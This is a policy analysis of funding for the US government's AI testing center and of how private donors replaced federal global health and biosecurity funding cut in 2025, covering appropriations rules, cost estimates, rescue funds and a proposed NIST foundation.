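Congress set the center's 2026 budget in the explanatory statement accompanying the spending bill. It directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" of NIST's AI money to the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The instruction sets no minimum for the center, so NIST could give it less than $10 million and still comply. This is much weaker than the binding minimums Congress wrote for many global health programs that year. The center still has some protection, because agencies covered by the bill need the appropriations committees' approval before they reduce a program listed in the report.

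The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, which it spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million. If Congress keeps the center's appropriation at $10 million for 2027 and nothing replaces the loan, the center will have about a third less to spend.

The administration's request for 2027 would avoid that. According to IFP, the $27 million consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for new work, including rapid testing of the most advanced systems and evaluations of Chinese models. The administration prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. IFP describes these models as a significant jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own, which strengthens the case for the money.

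It is not yet clear how much Congress will provide. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill that funds NIST, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for the center. It also does not specify whether the $1.1 billion is for all of NIST, which received $1.85 billion in 2026, or only for its main research account, which received $1.2 billion. The research account seems more likely, because the Senate bills keep most civilian research close to its 2026 funding, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. In that case NIST could afford the center's increase, but the money would have to come from an account that had shrunk slightly.

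The government is funded by a continuing resolution that expires on December 11, 2026, so the center probably can't begin the expansion until Congress passes a full-year bill.

The administration can give the center more money without waiting for Congress. IFP calculates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70 percent of the main research account, although the "up to" wording might limit how much they could move to the center. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could pay the center to evaluate models for them. The department could probably cover much of the shortfall from money it already controls, which is relevant to any donor considering a gift to cover it.

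### How much would be enough?

IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of what the center needs. It listed the tasks in the AI Action Plan and in Lutnick's 2025 announcement, then estimated the staff and money each would require. IFP estimated that an "equipped" center that could carry out every task would cost $84 million a year, and a "limited" one that could do only the essentials would cost $26 million.

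| Task | Cost at an equipped center | What a limited center would mostly give up |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Hackathons and joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | Anything beyond basic tests and baseline standards |
| Monitor AI progress and run the tests | $13.7 million | Close work with intelligence agencies, and help in setting up a system for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks |
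| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | Standards for responding to AI incidents, and protection of AI companies' secrets |

These four items add up to $52 million. The other $32 million pays for leadership, support staff, overhead, outside contractors and computing. IFP assumes a technical expert earns $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and costs the center about $350,000 in total. At that rate, $52 million would pay for about 150 people. The center's current appropriation would pay for fewer than 30, with nothing left for computing.

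A limited center would still do much of what funders worried about catastrophes want. It would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, including whether they could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But it would run fewer kinds of tests, less often, and would have little capacity to work with industry or other governments. The administration's $27 million request is almost exactly enough for a center like this.

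The estimates are rough. IFP consulted people at leading AI evaluation organizations, who know what the work costs but may favor more of it. Applying one salary to everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. IFP also says its staffing figures for some of the hardest research are conservative, because much of that research can happen outside government.

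Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the House effort to strengthen the center, thinks it needs about $100 million a year. That is close to IFP's figure for an equipped center, but Obernolte has acknowledged that nobody can know the exact amount yet. The case for reaching about $26 million is stronger than the case for any specific higher figure, because the administration and an outside group both arrived at roughly that sum for a fairly modest set of duties.

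### The comparison with Britain

Advocates of a larger budget often point to the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times the center's funding, while ABC News put it at about eight times. The figures differ apparently because Transformer counted the loan, which brings the center's funding to $15 million, while ABC News counted only the $10 million appropriation. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, about what IFP thinks an equipped American center would cost. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff as the center.

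IFP also calculates that if the US spent the same share of its total government budget on its center as the UK does on its institute, the center would receive $850 million a year. This is a poor guide to what the center needs, because the cost of a test for bioweapons risk does not scale with the budget of the country running it.

Like its American counterpart, the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, but it works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. It still makes its findings public, which suggests that closeness to the head of government is not necessarily bad for a testing office. The American center has been drawn toward the White House while its findings stay private, which makes it much harder for outsiders to judge whether politics has affected its work.

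### What Congress might change

No law sets out the center's current responsibilities, so an administration can change them without asking Congress. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would write them into law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

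Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. The committee's Republican chairman also wanted more than $20 million, and its senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment. Transformer explains that a House rule caps what bills like this one can authorize at a level set by the Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million. The low figure is therefore a poor measure of support for the center.

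Even if the bill becomes law, Congress could keep providing $10 million. If it provided the full $20 million, the center would have $5 million more than it had in 2026, including the loan, but still less than IFP's limited version would need. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expects the center could then do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

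The bill's main benefit would be stability. A center established in law would be harder to abolish and might recruit more easily. But that protection is limited, as the empty White House pandemic office shows. The center could still lack a permanent director, and senior officials could still ignore it.

Some lawmakers want to move the center out of NIST. The bill calls for a study of the move, and members of the House science committee have discussed the departments of Energy, State and Defense as possible homes. They worry that the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, exists to promote economic growth, and that this can conflict with testing products for danger. The Department of Energy also has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving the center might reduce the conflict but would not necessarily protect it from the White House.

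A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million for the center and have it license the private organizations that audit AI models. Obernolte wrote it with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It has little chance in this Congress because it would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats oppose the override as drafted. A separate bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation to raise private money for NIST. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its current session ends in early January 2027.

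### What the White House accord leaves to auditors

On September 29, 2026, the day of the order on "Super Intelligence", President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

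The White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord therefore gives private auditors a large role in checking the companies' safety work, and each company will choose and pay its own auditors.

That is better than having no outside check. An auditor with good access might catch a company ignoring its own safety rules, which the center would be unlikely to see from outside. But an audit of internal controls mainly checks whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them, while the center tests what the model itself can do. A company could follow all its procedures and still release a model that gives real help to someone making a pathogen, if none of those procedures tested for that well enough.

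An auditor paid by the company it audits also has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but in the US a regulator inspects the firms that audit public companies, and securities law backs up their work. The AI accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The Great American AI Act would require auditors to be licensed, but companies could still ignore their recommendations.

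Private auditors would also struggle to do some of the center's work, even if they were well funded and fully independent. IFP expects the center to develop tests for biological, chemical and nuclear risks with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and to draw on classified information about how other countries use AI. The accord also does not cover foreign developers. An auditor working for OpenAI will not examine a Chinese model for dangerous capabilities or backdoors, so the US government will still need its own testers to do so.

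## How much have funders replaced, and how much could they?

Private donors have put roughly $260 million into rescuing work that the US government stopped funding in 2025, counting only the larger efforts with published totals. Almost all of it went to general health aid, such as malaria prevention and treatment for malnourished children. Biosecurity work received a little over $2 million, most of it for a network of measles laboratories.

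### How the cuts compare with private giving

Charles Kenny wrote in the Center for Global Development's *Foundations in a World of Falling Aid Flows* that the administration's proposed and enacted cuts to the main foreign aid accounts came to about $8.3 billion. US foundations gave about $6 billion a year to international development between 2016 and 2019. They give more now, but Kenny concluded that they could not replace the lost money unless they stopped doing almost everything else. The Gates Foundation alone could just about cover the cuts with the $9 billion it planned to spend in 2026, but it too would have to stop doing almost everything else.

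The $8.3 billion is only a rough guide to the loss. It includes cuts that Congress had not passed when Kenny wrote, and Congress later provided much more foreign aid than the administration requested.

Foundations have enough assets to cover a year of the cuts. US foundations hold more than $1.6 trillion, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, and another $250 billion sits in donor-advised funds, where donors set money aside for charity before choosing who gets it. One year of the cuts is less than half of one percent of the combined total. Replacing the money permanently is much harder. It would take a $166 billion endowment paying out 5 percent a year, or about a tenth of US foundations' assets.

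Donors have also shown that they can move faster than they did in 2025. They mobilized more than $10 billion in the first six months of the covid pandemic, according to another article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. *Federal Public Health Funding May Soon Evaporate. Here's How Philanthropy Should Prepare* (2025), in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, gives a narrower count of $3.6 billion in pandemic relief from US philanthropies over two years, about 10 percent of their giving. When it was published, the administration was proposing to cut more than $1 billion a year from state and local preparedness. At their covid pace, funders could have covered that for a year or two, but the head of a New York preparedness institute, who wrote the article, thought they could not keep it up.

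Kenny quotes Rob Nabors of the Gates Foundation as saying that no foundation or group of foundations could provide the funding, workforce, expertise or leadership that the US had provided to fight disease, hunger and poverty. Even a foundation with a much larger endowment would still lack the workforce, expertise and leadership.

Biosecurity is a smaller field than foreign aid, but private funding there is also small compared with government funding. Coefficient Giving, the field's most prominent funder, has made more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million, according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. It began about five years before covid, so that total covers roughly a decade of work. Congress provided about four times as much for global health security in fiscal 2026 alone. US contributions to CEPI and the Pandemic Fund came to $350 million in fiscal 2024, also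 more than Coefficient Giving's published total.

A funder would have to replace only the cut, not the whole budget. On paper, Congress provided about $150 million less for global health security in 2026 than in 2024. Coefficient Giving expected to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants in 2026, so even its entire biosecurity program might not have covered the difference. An endowment would need about $3 billion to pay out $150 million every year.

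The AI center's gap is much smaller. Beyond its appropriation, the limited version of IFP's center would need another $16 million a year, and the equipped version another $74 million. Coefficient Giving could cover the $16 million with less than a sixth of what it expected to spend on biosecurity in 2026, without reducing its AI safety grants. It has given more than that to a government program before, with a $45 million grant to Development Innovation Ventures, which tested low-cost new ideas for aid, when the program was still a division of USAID (Associated Press, *A Division of USAID Relaunches as a Nonprofit*, 2026).

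The $74 million would be a serious commitment, but a few large donors could cover it together if the law let the center accept their money. The center mostly needs specialists and computing time for one office, while global health security work is spread across dozens of countries and must be funded every year.

### The emergency funds

Donors were slow to respond at first. Nearly four months after the freeze, a group of health charity leaders and funders complained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that none of the rapid fundraising efforts had reported raising more than $3 million. Foundations had told the group that they feared legal threats and political retaliation, including a freeze on their assets. Some also worried that giving more now would leave them less to give later. The group wanted foundations to spend more, but the fundraising records support its complaint. The Rapid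 Response Fund did not pass $10 million until July.

Project Resource Optimization (PRO) became the largest of these efforts. Its founders began with public records of what USAID had committed in fiscal 2024 and ranked programs mainly by outcomes per dollar. They also asked whether a program had a real funding gap, how urgent it was, whether someone else would deliver the service anyway, and whether a longer-term funder could take over later. PRO recommends only services with strong evidence behind them and draws heavily on the Lives Saved Tool, a Johns Hopkins model, according to the DIV Fund's *Project Resource Optimization*.

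PRO's staff then worked with each organization to cut its budget to the essentials. By September 2025, donors had given more than $110 million, enough to fund all of the about 80 projects on PRO's first list. The Center for Global Development's *PRO Initiative Reaches Funding Milestone for about 80 Projects and $110M raised* (2025) forecast that the money would provide malnutrition treatment for 1.35 million people, safe water for 250,000 and basic health services for more than 35 million. These figures don't measure how many people would have gone without those services otherwise. PRO has since raised more than $140 million in total, for more than 90 projects in 37 countries.

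This was a sensible way to save lives quickly, but it put biosecurity at a disadvantage. Funders can estimate how many deaths a malnutrition clinic will prevent this year, but they can't do the same for a laboratory that might catch the next pandemic early, because its value depends mostly on a rare event whose probability nobody knows. The services PRO gives as examples include immunization and mass treatment of tropical diseases, but not outbreak surveillance or training for epidemiologists.

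The smaller Rapid Response Fund raised $13.1 million from more than 1,300 donors between February and August 2025 and supported 13 programs. It looked first for severe shortfalls in the places the freeze had hit hardest, then for evidence of cost-effectiveness, and tried not to duplicate other donors' grants. Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) estimates that the grants will save 4,718 lives, or about one for every $2,800.

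That estimate is probably somewhat generous. It comes from the charities that ran the fund, and it depends on how many of the programs would have survived without help. Some organizations had other money. Beaty reported that Village Enterprise, which runs an antipoverty program in Rwanda, received $1.3 million through PRO but also raised $2 million from its own supporters and drew on an unrestricted $7 million gift from MacKenzie Scott in 2023.

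One of the fund's grants solved a common problem with emergency appeals, which is that a clinic may close even if donors provide part of the money it needs. Catholic Relief Services needed $2.5 million for health and nutrition facilities in Sudan. The fund promised 30 percent if other donors committed the remaining 70 percent before the facilities closed. They did, and 11 facilities stayed open.

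The benefit of a donation also depends on what would otherwise have happened to the money. A dollar that a foundation moves from one good health charity to another saves fewer lives, on balance, than a dollar that would otherwise have sat in an account. PRO raised some money of the second kind. Jacob and Annie Ma-Weaver, a San Francisco couple who had only vague plans to give away their savings, gave its projects more than $1 million. Rob Rosenbaum, PRO's team lead, told Beaty that money from such donors was "the most important dollar that we can move".

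The surge in donations did not last. The Rapid Response Fund stopped taking donations on August 31, 2025, because its founders had concluded that the freeze was the new normal for US aid. In *Philanthropic initiative launches long-term fund to replace USAID stopgap* (Ravelo, 2025), Katrina Sill of Founders Pledge said the drop in donations made sense because donors had only a short time to act before programs shut down. PRO also slowed, raising $110 million in roughly its first seven months but adding only about $30 million to its published total since.

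Founders Pledge replaced its half of the fund with the Catalytic Impact Fund, which supports new organizations and broader changes, such as better access to medicines, rather than keeping old programs alive. Its first grant, of $200,000, went to the Clinton Health Access Initiative to help health ministries stretch their shrinking budgets. It has also considered funding a network of organizations to shape future US foreign assistance. Founders Pledge expected to keep this strategy for at least two or three years. The fund would have been a poor fit for a canceled outbreak project that needed replacement funding in 2026.

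### GiveWell and the large foundations

GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and directs donations to the most cost-effective ones, moved more cautiously. By April 2025 it had approved about $18 million in response to the cuts, whereas the US had typically spent $12 billion to $15 billion a year on global health. GiveWell devoted a podcast episode, announced in *New podcast episode*, to explaining why it hadn't granted more. Caution was reasonable at that stage, because the government later resumed some of the projects and payments it had stopped.

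In its 2025 grantmaking year, GiveWell made 25 grants worth about $53 million in direct response to the cuts, most of it for malaria. That was 13 percent of the $418 million it granted. GiveWell ranks programs by what a dollar achieves, so canceled programs had to compete on the same terms as everything else it could support.

Some of the $53 million took the form of guarantees, which work well when the government withholds money. A program that expects a government payment may not risk hiring staff or ordering drugs until it arrives. If a funder promises to pay should the government fail to, the program can go ahead. If the government does pay, the funder can usually spend the money on something else. GiveWell also helped seasonal malaria campaigns in six countries go ahead on time, which matters because the drugs do little good if they arrive after the season.

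The largest foundations mostly did not backfill the cuts. The Gates Foundation is speeding up its spending, but Kenny notes that this is unrelated to the aid cuts. The foundation's $2.5 billion commitment to women's health pays for research and development, while the US cuts mainly hit service delivery, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gates Foundation to Invest $2.5 Billion in Women’s Health*. The Skoll and MacArthur foundations promised to give more, which helps the fields they support, but grantees that had lost USAID money had no particular claim to the increase.

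Development Innovation Ventures was an exception. Its former leaders relaunched it in February 2026 as an independent nonprofit, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from Coefficient Giving and an anonymous donor. PRO is now part of the fund. The first $20 million went to 24 projects that had lost their USAID grants, according to Devex's *The DIV Fund*. The other $28 million is for grants over four years, according to the DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026). That averages $7 million a year, but the fund wants to grant $25 million a year, a little more than half of its old budget at USAID, so it still has a lot of money to raise.

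The Associated Press attributes this success partly to the team's existing relationships with donors and partly to its modest budget. The projects the team backs also tend to eventually get local government funding or earn their own revenue, so donors can expect to stop paying. But outbreak surveillance has no customers, and the governments that benefit most from it are often too poor to fund it.

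### Rescues closer to biosecurity

The clearest private rescue of biosecurity work involved the Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network. Its more than 700 laboratories test samples from suspected outbreaks, and some also watch for yellow fever, mpox and covid. The WHO coordinates the network, which the CDC had funded for 25 years when the administration cut that support, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The WHO's director general warned of "imminent shutdown".

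In May 2025 the WHO Foundation (2025), a separate charity that raises money for the WHO's work, appealed for $3.6 million to keep the laboratory network functioning globally and protect 20 priority laboratories in Africa. The ELMA Vaccines and Immunization Foundation offered to match up to $2 million in donations. Running the whole network and the WHO's measles and rubella program costs $22 million a year.

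The appeal raised $2 million, according to the WHO Foundation's *Disease Detection*. ELMA gave $1 million, and the Skoll Foundation, Delta Philanthropies and individual donors gave the rest, so the other donors seem to have claimed only half of the match. The WHO Foundation says the money kept testing and sample transport running without interruption and helped contain outbreaks in 22 African countries. It has an interest in reporting success, but the laboratories had not shut down, which is a good result for $2 million. The money covered only 9 percent of the annual cost, and the foundation was still looking for donors.

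The size of the funding gap does not easily explain the network's troubles, since its full annual cost is less than half of what the DIV Fund raised from two donors. The WHO's involvement may have put off some American donors. The more likely explanation is that charities that count lives saved could not easily estimate a laboratory's value, and funders worried about engineered pandemics did not see measles as their problem.

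Funders gave much more to save the Demographic and Health Surveys, which collect data on births, deaths and health from households in poorer countries. USAID had supported the surveys for 40 years. In early 2025 the administration canceled a five-year, $236.8 million contract with ICF, the company that runs them, and more than two dozen surveys stopped, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. In July the Gates Foundation committed $39 million over three years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million.

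The Gates money was a bridge grant, meant to finish surveys already under way, keep the data available and give others time to find a permanent arrangement. By May 2026, ICF had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys in progress, according to the Population Reference Bureau's conference report *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program*. Keeping these surveys going was valuable because they supply 57 percent of the data behind the UN's child mortality estimates for the least developed countries.

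But the Gates Foundation is paying $13 million a year, while the US contract averaged $47 million. Countries and other donors, such as the World Bank, pay for some surveys themselves, which narrows the gap. The DHS Program, as ICF calls the surveys, can keep its website and data archive running but no longer has staff to support its user forum or training site. The foundation has had limited success in attracting other donors, and its grant ends in 2028. "I don't really know what the result will be," the foundation's Jacob Adetunji said. The surveys also do little for biosecurity directly, because they track slow changes in a population's health and would not spot an outbreak.

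CIDRAP started the Vaccine Integrity Project with far less money, launching it in April 2025 with a $240,000 gift from Alumbra, a foundation established by the philanthropist Christy Walton. The project's founders feared that the federal system for reviewing vaccines would stop giving reliable advice. Its first review pooled 590 studies of vaccines for covid, flu and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and 24 doctors examined the results. The work resembled reviews that the CDC had routinely provided, according to the Star Tribune's *U-led vaccine project seeks to counter federal inaction, misinformation*.

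By May 2026, the Vaccine Integrity Project had also reviewed the evidence on hepatitis B vaccination at birth, HPV vaccines and whooping cough vaccination during pregnancy. It found no benefit in delaying the hepatitis B dose (Vaccine Integrity Project, 2026). It was working with the American Medical Association so that medical societies could release their recommendations together before the next winter.

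A private group can do this work cheaply because the studies already exist and the reviewers need no laboratories or field staff, though the full cost is higher than the $240,000 in seed money. Official recommendations are harder to replace. When the project began, CIDRAP's director, Michael Osterholm, said there was "no alternative" to the federal committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, CIDRAP reported. In June 2026 the Vaccine Integrity Project began designing options that future federal health officials could adopt, which is closer to advocating for restoration than to replacing the government.

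Disease-alert networks seem to have attracted less attention. ProMED, which collects and circulates early reports of outbreaks, depends partly on public donations. Its parent organization, ISID, asks for one-time gifts, monthly donations and grants from donor-advised funds.

| Response | Money | Period | How funders chose | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | More than $140 million | Since February 2025; 12 months for each of the first 80 or so projects | Cost-effectiveness, urgency, a real funding gap | More than 90 projects funded; general health and humanitarian aid |
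| Rapid Response Fund | $13.1 million | February to August 2025 | Severe shortfalls, then cost-effectiveness | 13 programs; an estimated 4,718 lives saved; general health aid |
| GiveWell | About $53 million | 2025 grantmaking year | Cost-effectiveness against all its other options | 25 grants, mostly for malaria |
| DIV Fund | $48 million, including $20 million for old projects | Four years for the other $28 million | Evidence of impact and potential to grow | 24 orphaned projects funded; general development |
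| Household surveys | $43 million | Gates grant ends in 2028 | Finish surveys under way and keep the data open | Six datasets released in six months; health data |
| Measles laboratories | $2 million | 2025 | Priority laboratories and high-risk African countries | Testing continued; biosecurity |
| Vaccine Integrity Project | $240,000 to start | Since April 2025 | Evidence reviews that the federal government might stop providing reliably | Reviews of four groups of vaccines; biosecurity |

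The rescues add up to roughly $260 million, about 3 percent of Kenny's $8.3 billion, excluding the DIV Fund's money for new projects and about $11 million that was probably double-counted. The true total is higher, because many foundations and individuals gave without announcing it. For biosecurity, the identifiable rescues amount to less than 2 percent of the $150 million cut from a single year's appropriation, so unannounced gifts would have to be far larger than the identifiable ones to replace much of that cut.

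### Did catastrophic-risk funders change course?

Coefficient Giving increased its biosecurity spending in 2026, but apparently not because of the cuts. Its call for proposals that year sought ways to prevent engineered biological threats and to respond better if prevention fails. Coefficient Giving said it wanted to "spend more and spend faster" because progress in AI and biotechnology was making these threats more urgent. For example, AI might help someone build a biological weapon, or well-meaning scientists might create mirror bacteria, which are built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that natural life uses.

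The call was open to anyone, so people who had lost federal jobs or grants could apply. Coefficient Giving also directed individuals who wanted to move into biosecurity to a separate career grant program. A dismissed CDC scientist might get money through either route, but for new work on engineered threats rather than the surveillance they used to do.

The reasoning behind these priorities predates the cuts. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* argued that governments spend billions on health security but mostly neglect the most extreme pandemics, so private donors should concentrate on those. Its author, Christian Ruhl, now works on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. If the paper's argument is right, the 2025 cuts mostly removed funding that wasn't for preventing the worst cases, and the best private grants are much the same as before.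 Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grantees work on things like affordable respirators for essential workers, ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, none of which depended mainly on USAID.

Some of the new tools need the old networks, which weakens this argument. Coefficient Giving also supports metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Somebody still has to collect the sample, transport it and act on the result. As more of that work disappears, ordinary surveillance becomes more valuable to a funder who cares only about extreme pandemics.

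This would have been a strong reason to change course in early 2025, when the whole system seemed likely to collapse. It became weaker once Congress preserved most of the money. Dropping work on engineered threats to cover a 12 percent reduction in a billion-dollar budget would have been a poor trade. The measles network needed much less money. Its emergency appeal fell $1.6 million short, less than 2 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on biosecurity the following year.

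## Which government functions can private money take over, and should it?

Donors can pay for most of the research, training and testing that the government has stopped funding, as long as the work is done outside government. Giving the money to a federal agency is harder, because Congress controls agencies partly by limiting what they can spend. The law allows several exceptions, but all of them require the agency's consent, so they are a poor remedy when the agency's leaders ordered the cut.

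### Why a donor can't simply write a check

A federal agency generally may not add outside money to its appropriation unless a law permits it. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) explains that an appropriation sets a ceiling on a program as well as funding it. If Congress gave a program $10 million and the agency raised another $10 million from donors, the program would be twice the size Congress approved.

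GAO derives this rule from three statutes. The first, which dates from 1849, requires officials to deposit any money they receive for the government in the Treasury, and they then need an appropriation to withdraw it. The second limits appropriated money to the purposes Congress chose. The third makes it a crime for outsiders to pay or supplement a federal employee's salary for official duties, and for the employee to accept the money. A foundation therefore can't raise an AI tester's federal salary to match what a technology company would pay.

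A related law bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or property, so dismissed CDC scientists can't simply return to their old jobs and work for free.

Agencies can't avoid these limits by having someone else pay their bills. The Small Business Administration hired a contractor to help review lenders and required the lenders to pay the contractor. The money never passed through the agency, but GAO ruled in 2004 that the agency had used it to cover its own expenses. By the same reasoning, the AI center probably couldn't make AI companies pay a contractor to test their models unless Congress allowed it. A donor who funds a nonprofit's own tests doesn't have this problem, because the center never owed anyone for those tests.

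### The exceptions

The simplest exception is a gift. Anyone can give money to the United States, but it goes into the Treasury's general fund, where Congress can spend it on anything. An agency needs legal authority to keep a gift for its own work, and many agencies have it. The Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary accept gifts for the service's work, which includes the CDC's. The State Department can accept gifts with conditions attached, and the commerce secretary can accept gifts that support the Commerce Department's work.

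A donor writes to the head of an agency, offering money for a stated purpose. If the agency's gift law covers that purpose and its leaders want the money, the agency deposits it in a trust fund at the Treasury and spends it on the donor's terms. The money is now public, so it can pay only for work the agency is already authorized to do. A gift that would commit the government to large expenses in later years probably needs its own law. A donor couldn't, for example, give the CDC a new laboratory and assume that Congress would pay to run it.

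GAO concluded in 1945 that if Congress caps spending on an item, an agency with gift authority can use gifts to exceed the cap. The AI center might therefore be able to spend a donation on top of the "up to $10,000,000" that Congress gave it for 2026. The bigger obstacle is that the commerce secretary would have to accept the gift, and the secretary already controls money that could cover much of the center's shortfall.

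Donors can also support federal agencies through agency foundations. Congress has created seven for research agencies since the 1980s, according to a 2024 report by IFP. In 1992, Congress authorized the CDC Foundation as an independent charity and allowed the CDC's director to accept money and voluntary services from the foundation. The foundation can also hire people and buy supplies itself, without following federal hiring and purchasing procedures. Early in the covid pandemic, it raised nearly $600 million, distributed 8.5 million pieces of protective equipment and hired more than 3,000 health workers.

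The CDC Foundation has raised $2.2 billion since 1995, according to *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role* (Langevin 2024) puts the total at $1.6 billion. Even the lower figure averages more than $50 million a year, though covid accounts for a large share of the total. IFP reports that agency foundations have raised an average of $67 for every $1 they received from the government. That ratio overstates the benefit, because some donors would have given to similar causes anyway.

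The CDC Foundation works well when the CDC wants help that its own rules would delay. It is poorly suited to continuing work that the CDC's leaders have canceled, because it needs their cooperation.

An agency can also borrow staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or an eligible nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable by two more. The employee stays on the lender's payroll, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. If it reimburses none, a foundation can in effect pay for someone to do federal work, though the person must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules. IFP suggested placing technical fellows at NIST this way. Ten borrowed experts would enlarge the AI center's technical team by roughly a third and cost a donor about $3.5 million a year, at the rate IFP later used for the center's staff.

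The last route is a cooperative research and development agreement, in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share a project. The partner can contribute money, staff and equipment, while the laboratory can contribute anything except money. NIST used these agreements for the consortium it set up alongside the AI center. If the government loses interest, a nonprofit that was developing a test with federal scientists can continue alone, as long as the agreement lets it keep the data and the code.

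### A foundation for NIST

NIST has no foundation of its own. The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*, or EPIC Act, would create a nonprofit called the Foundation for Standards and Metrology (the science of measurement). The foundation could fund research and standards work, and transfer money or property to NIST. It could also give NIST's associates stipends, housing and health insurance. Associates are guest researchers and other non-employees who work with NIST staff, and there were about 2,700 of them in 2024. Because they aren't federal employees, the foundation could pay AI specialists in these roles much more than the civil service does.

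The commerce secretary would appoint the first 11 voting directors, if possible from a list drawn up by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. After that, the board would fill its own vacancies. No Commerce Department employee could vote, and nobody from the foundation could exercise administrative control over a federal employee. The foundation would have to publish its donors' names and any restrictions on their gifts. NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million to it each year, and the foundation would need a plan to support itself within five years.

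The bill would bar directors and staff from any decision that affected their own financial interests, but it requires only "appropriate limits" on donors' power to choose how the foundation uses their money, and it lets the board define those limits. An AI company could donate to the foundation while the AI center was testing that company's models. The Federation of American Scientists proposed firmer rules, under which donors would disclose their interests in a project and have no authority over how the foundation ran it.

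Supporters say the foundation would add to federal money rather than replace it. IFP says it "should not substitute for appropriations", and the office of Senator Coons, who sponsored the Senate bill, says private money would "supplement" federal research funding. But part of their case is that NIST is short of money. The Federation of American Scientists complained that Congress had given NIST less than it requested every year since fiscal 2022, and Langevin praised a similar foundation at the Department of Energy for "filling funding gaps". The bill requires the foundation to describe how it will avoid duplicating NIST's investments, but doesn't require Congress to maintain those investments.

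The foundation would probably start small. The agriculture department's equivalent raised $124 million in its first decade, or about $12 million a year. Congress cut NIST's laboratory programs by $13.25 million in fiscal 2026, to $843.9 million, according to NIST (2026). A NIST foundation raising about $12 million a year could have offset most of that one cut, but only if its donors had wanted to fund exactly the work NIST was dropping.

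The bill's prospects are poor for now. A House version got through committee in June 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 8673, the EPIC Act* (2024), but never became law. The EPIC Act was not among the ten bills on AI and related subjects that the committee approved in June 2026. At the same session, Representative Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have let the AI center hire enough technical experts to meet its obligations. Until Congress acts on either proposal, borrowed staff are probably the most practical help a donor can offer the center.

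### What can move outside government

Private money can take over a government function if an outside group with the same people and funding could do it about as well. Most programs include some functions that meet this test and some that don't.

| Function | What private money can do | What only governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Pay for most of it at universities and institutes | Give researchers access to classified data |
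| Training | Pay for courses, salaries and field placements | Post staff to embassies and foreign ministries |
| Data | Store, clean and publish what others choose to share | Require hospitals and laboratories to report |
| Health guidance | Review evidence and advise doctors | Make recommendations that trigger insurance coverage |
| AI model testing | Test public models, and unreleased ones if the developer agrees | Share classified threat information; restrict a dangerous model |
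| Foreign laboratories | Support laboratories whose governments agree | Negotiate access to dangerous pathogens |
| Vaccines | Pay for early development | Order doses for a whole country and protect manufacturers from lawsuits |
| Outbreak response | Hire workers and buy supplies | Impose quarantines and command other agencies |

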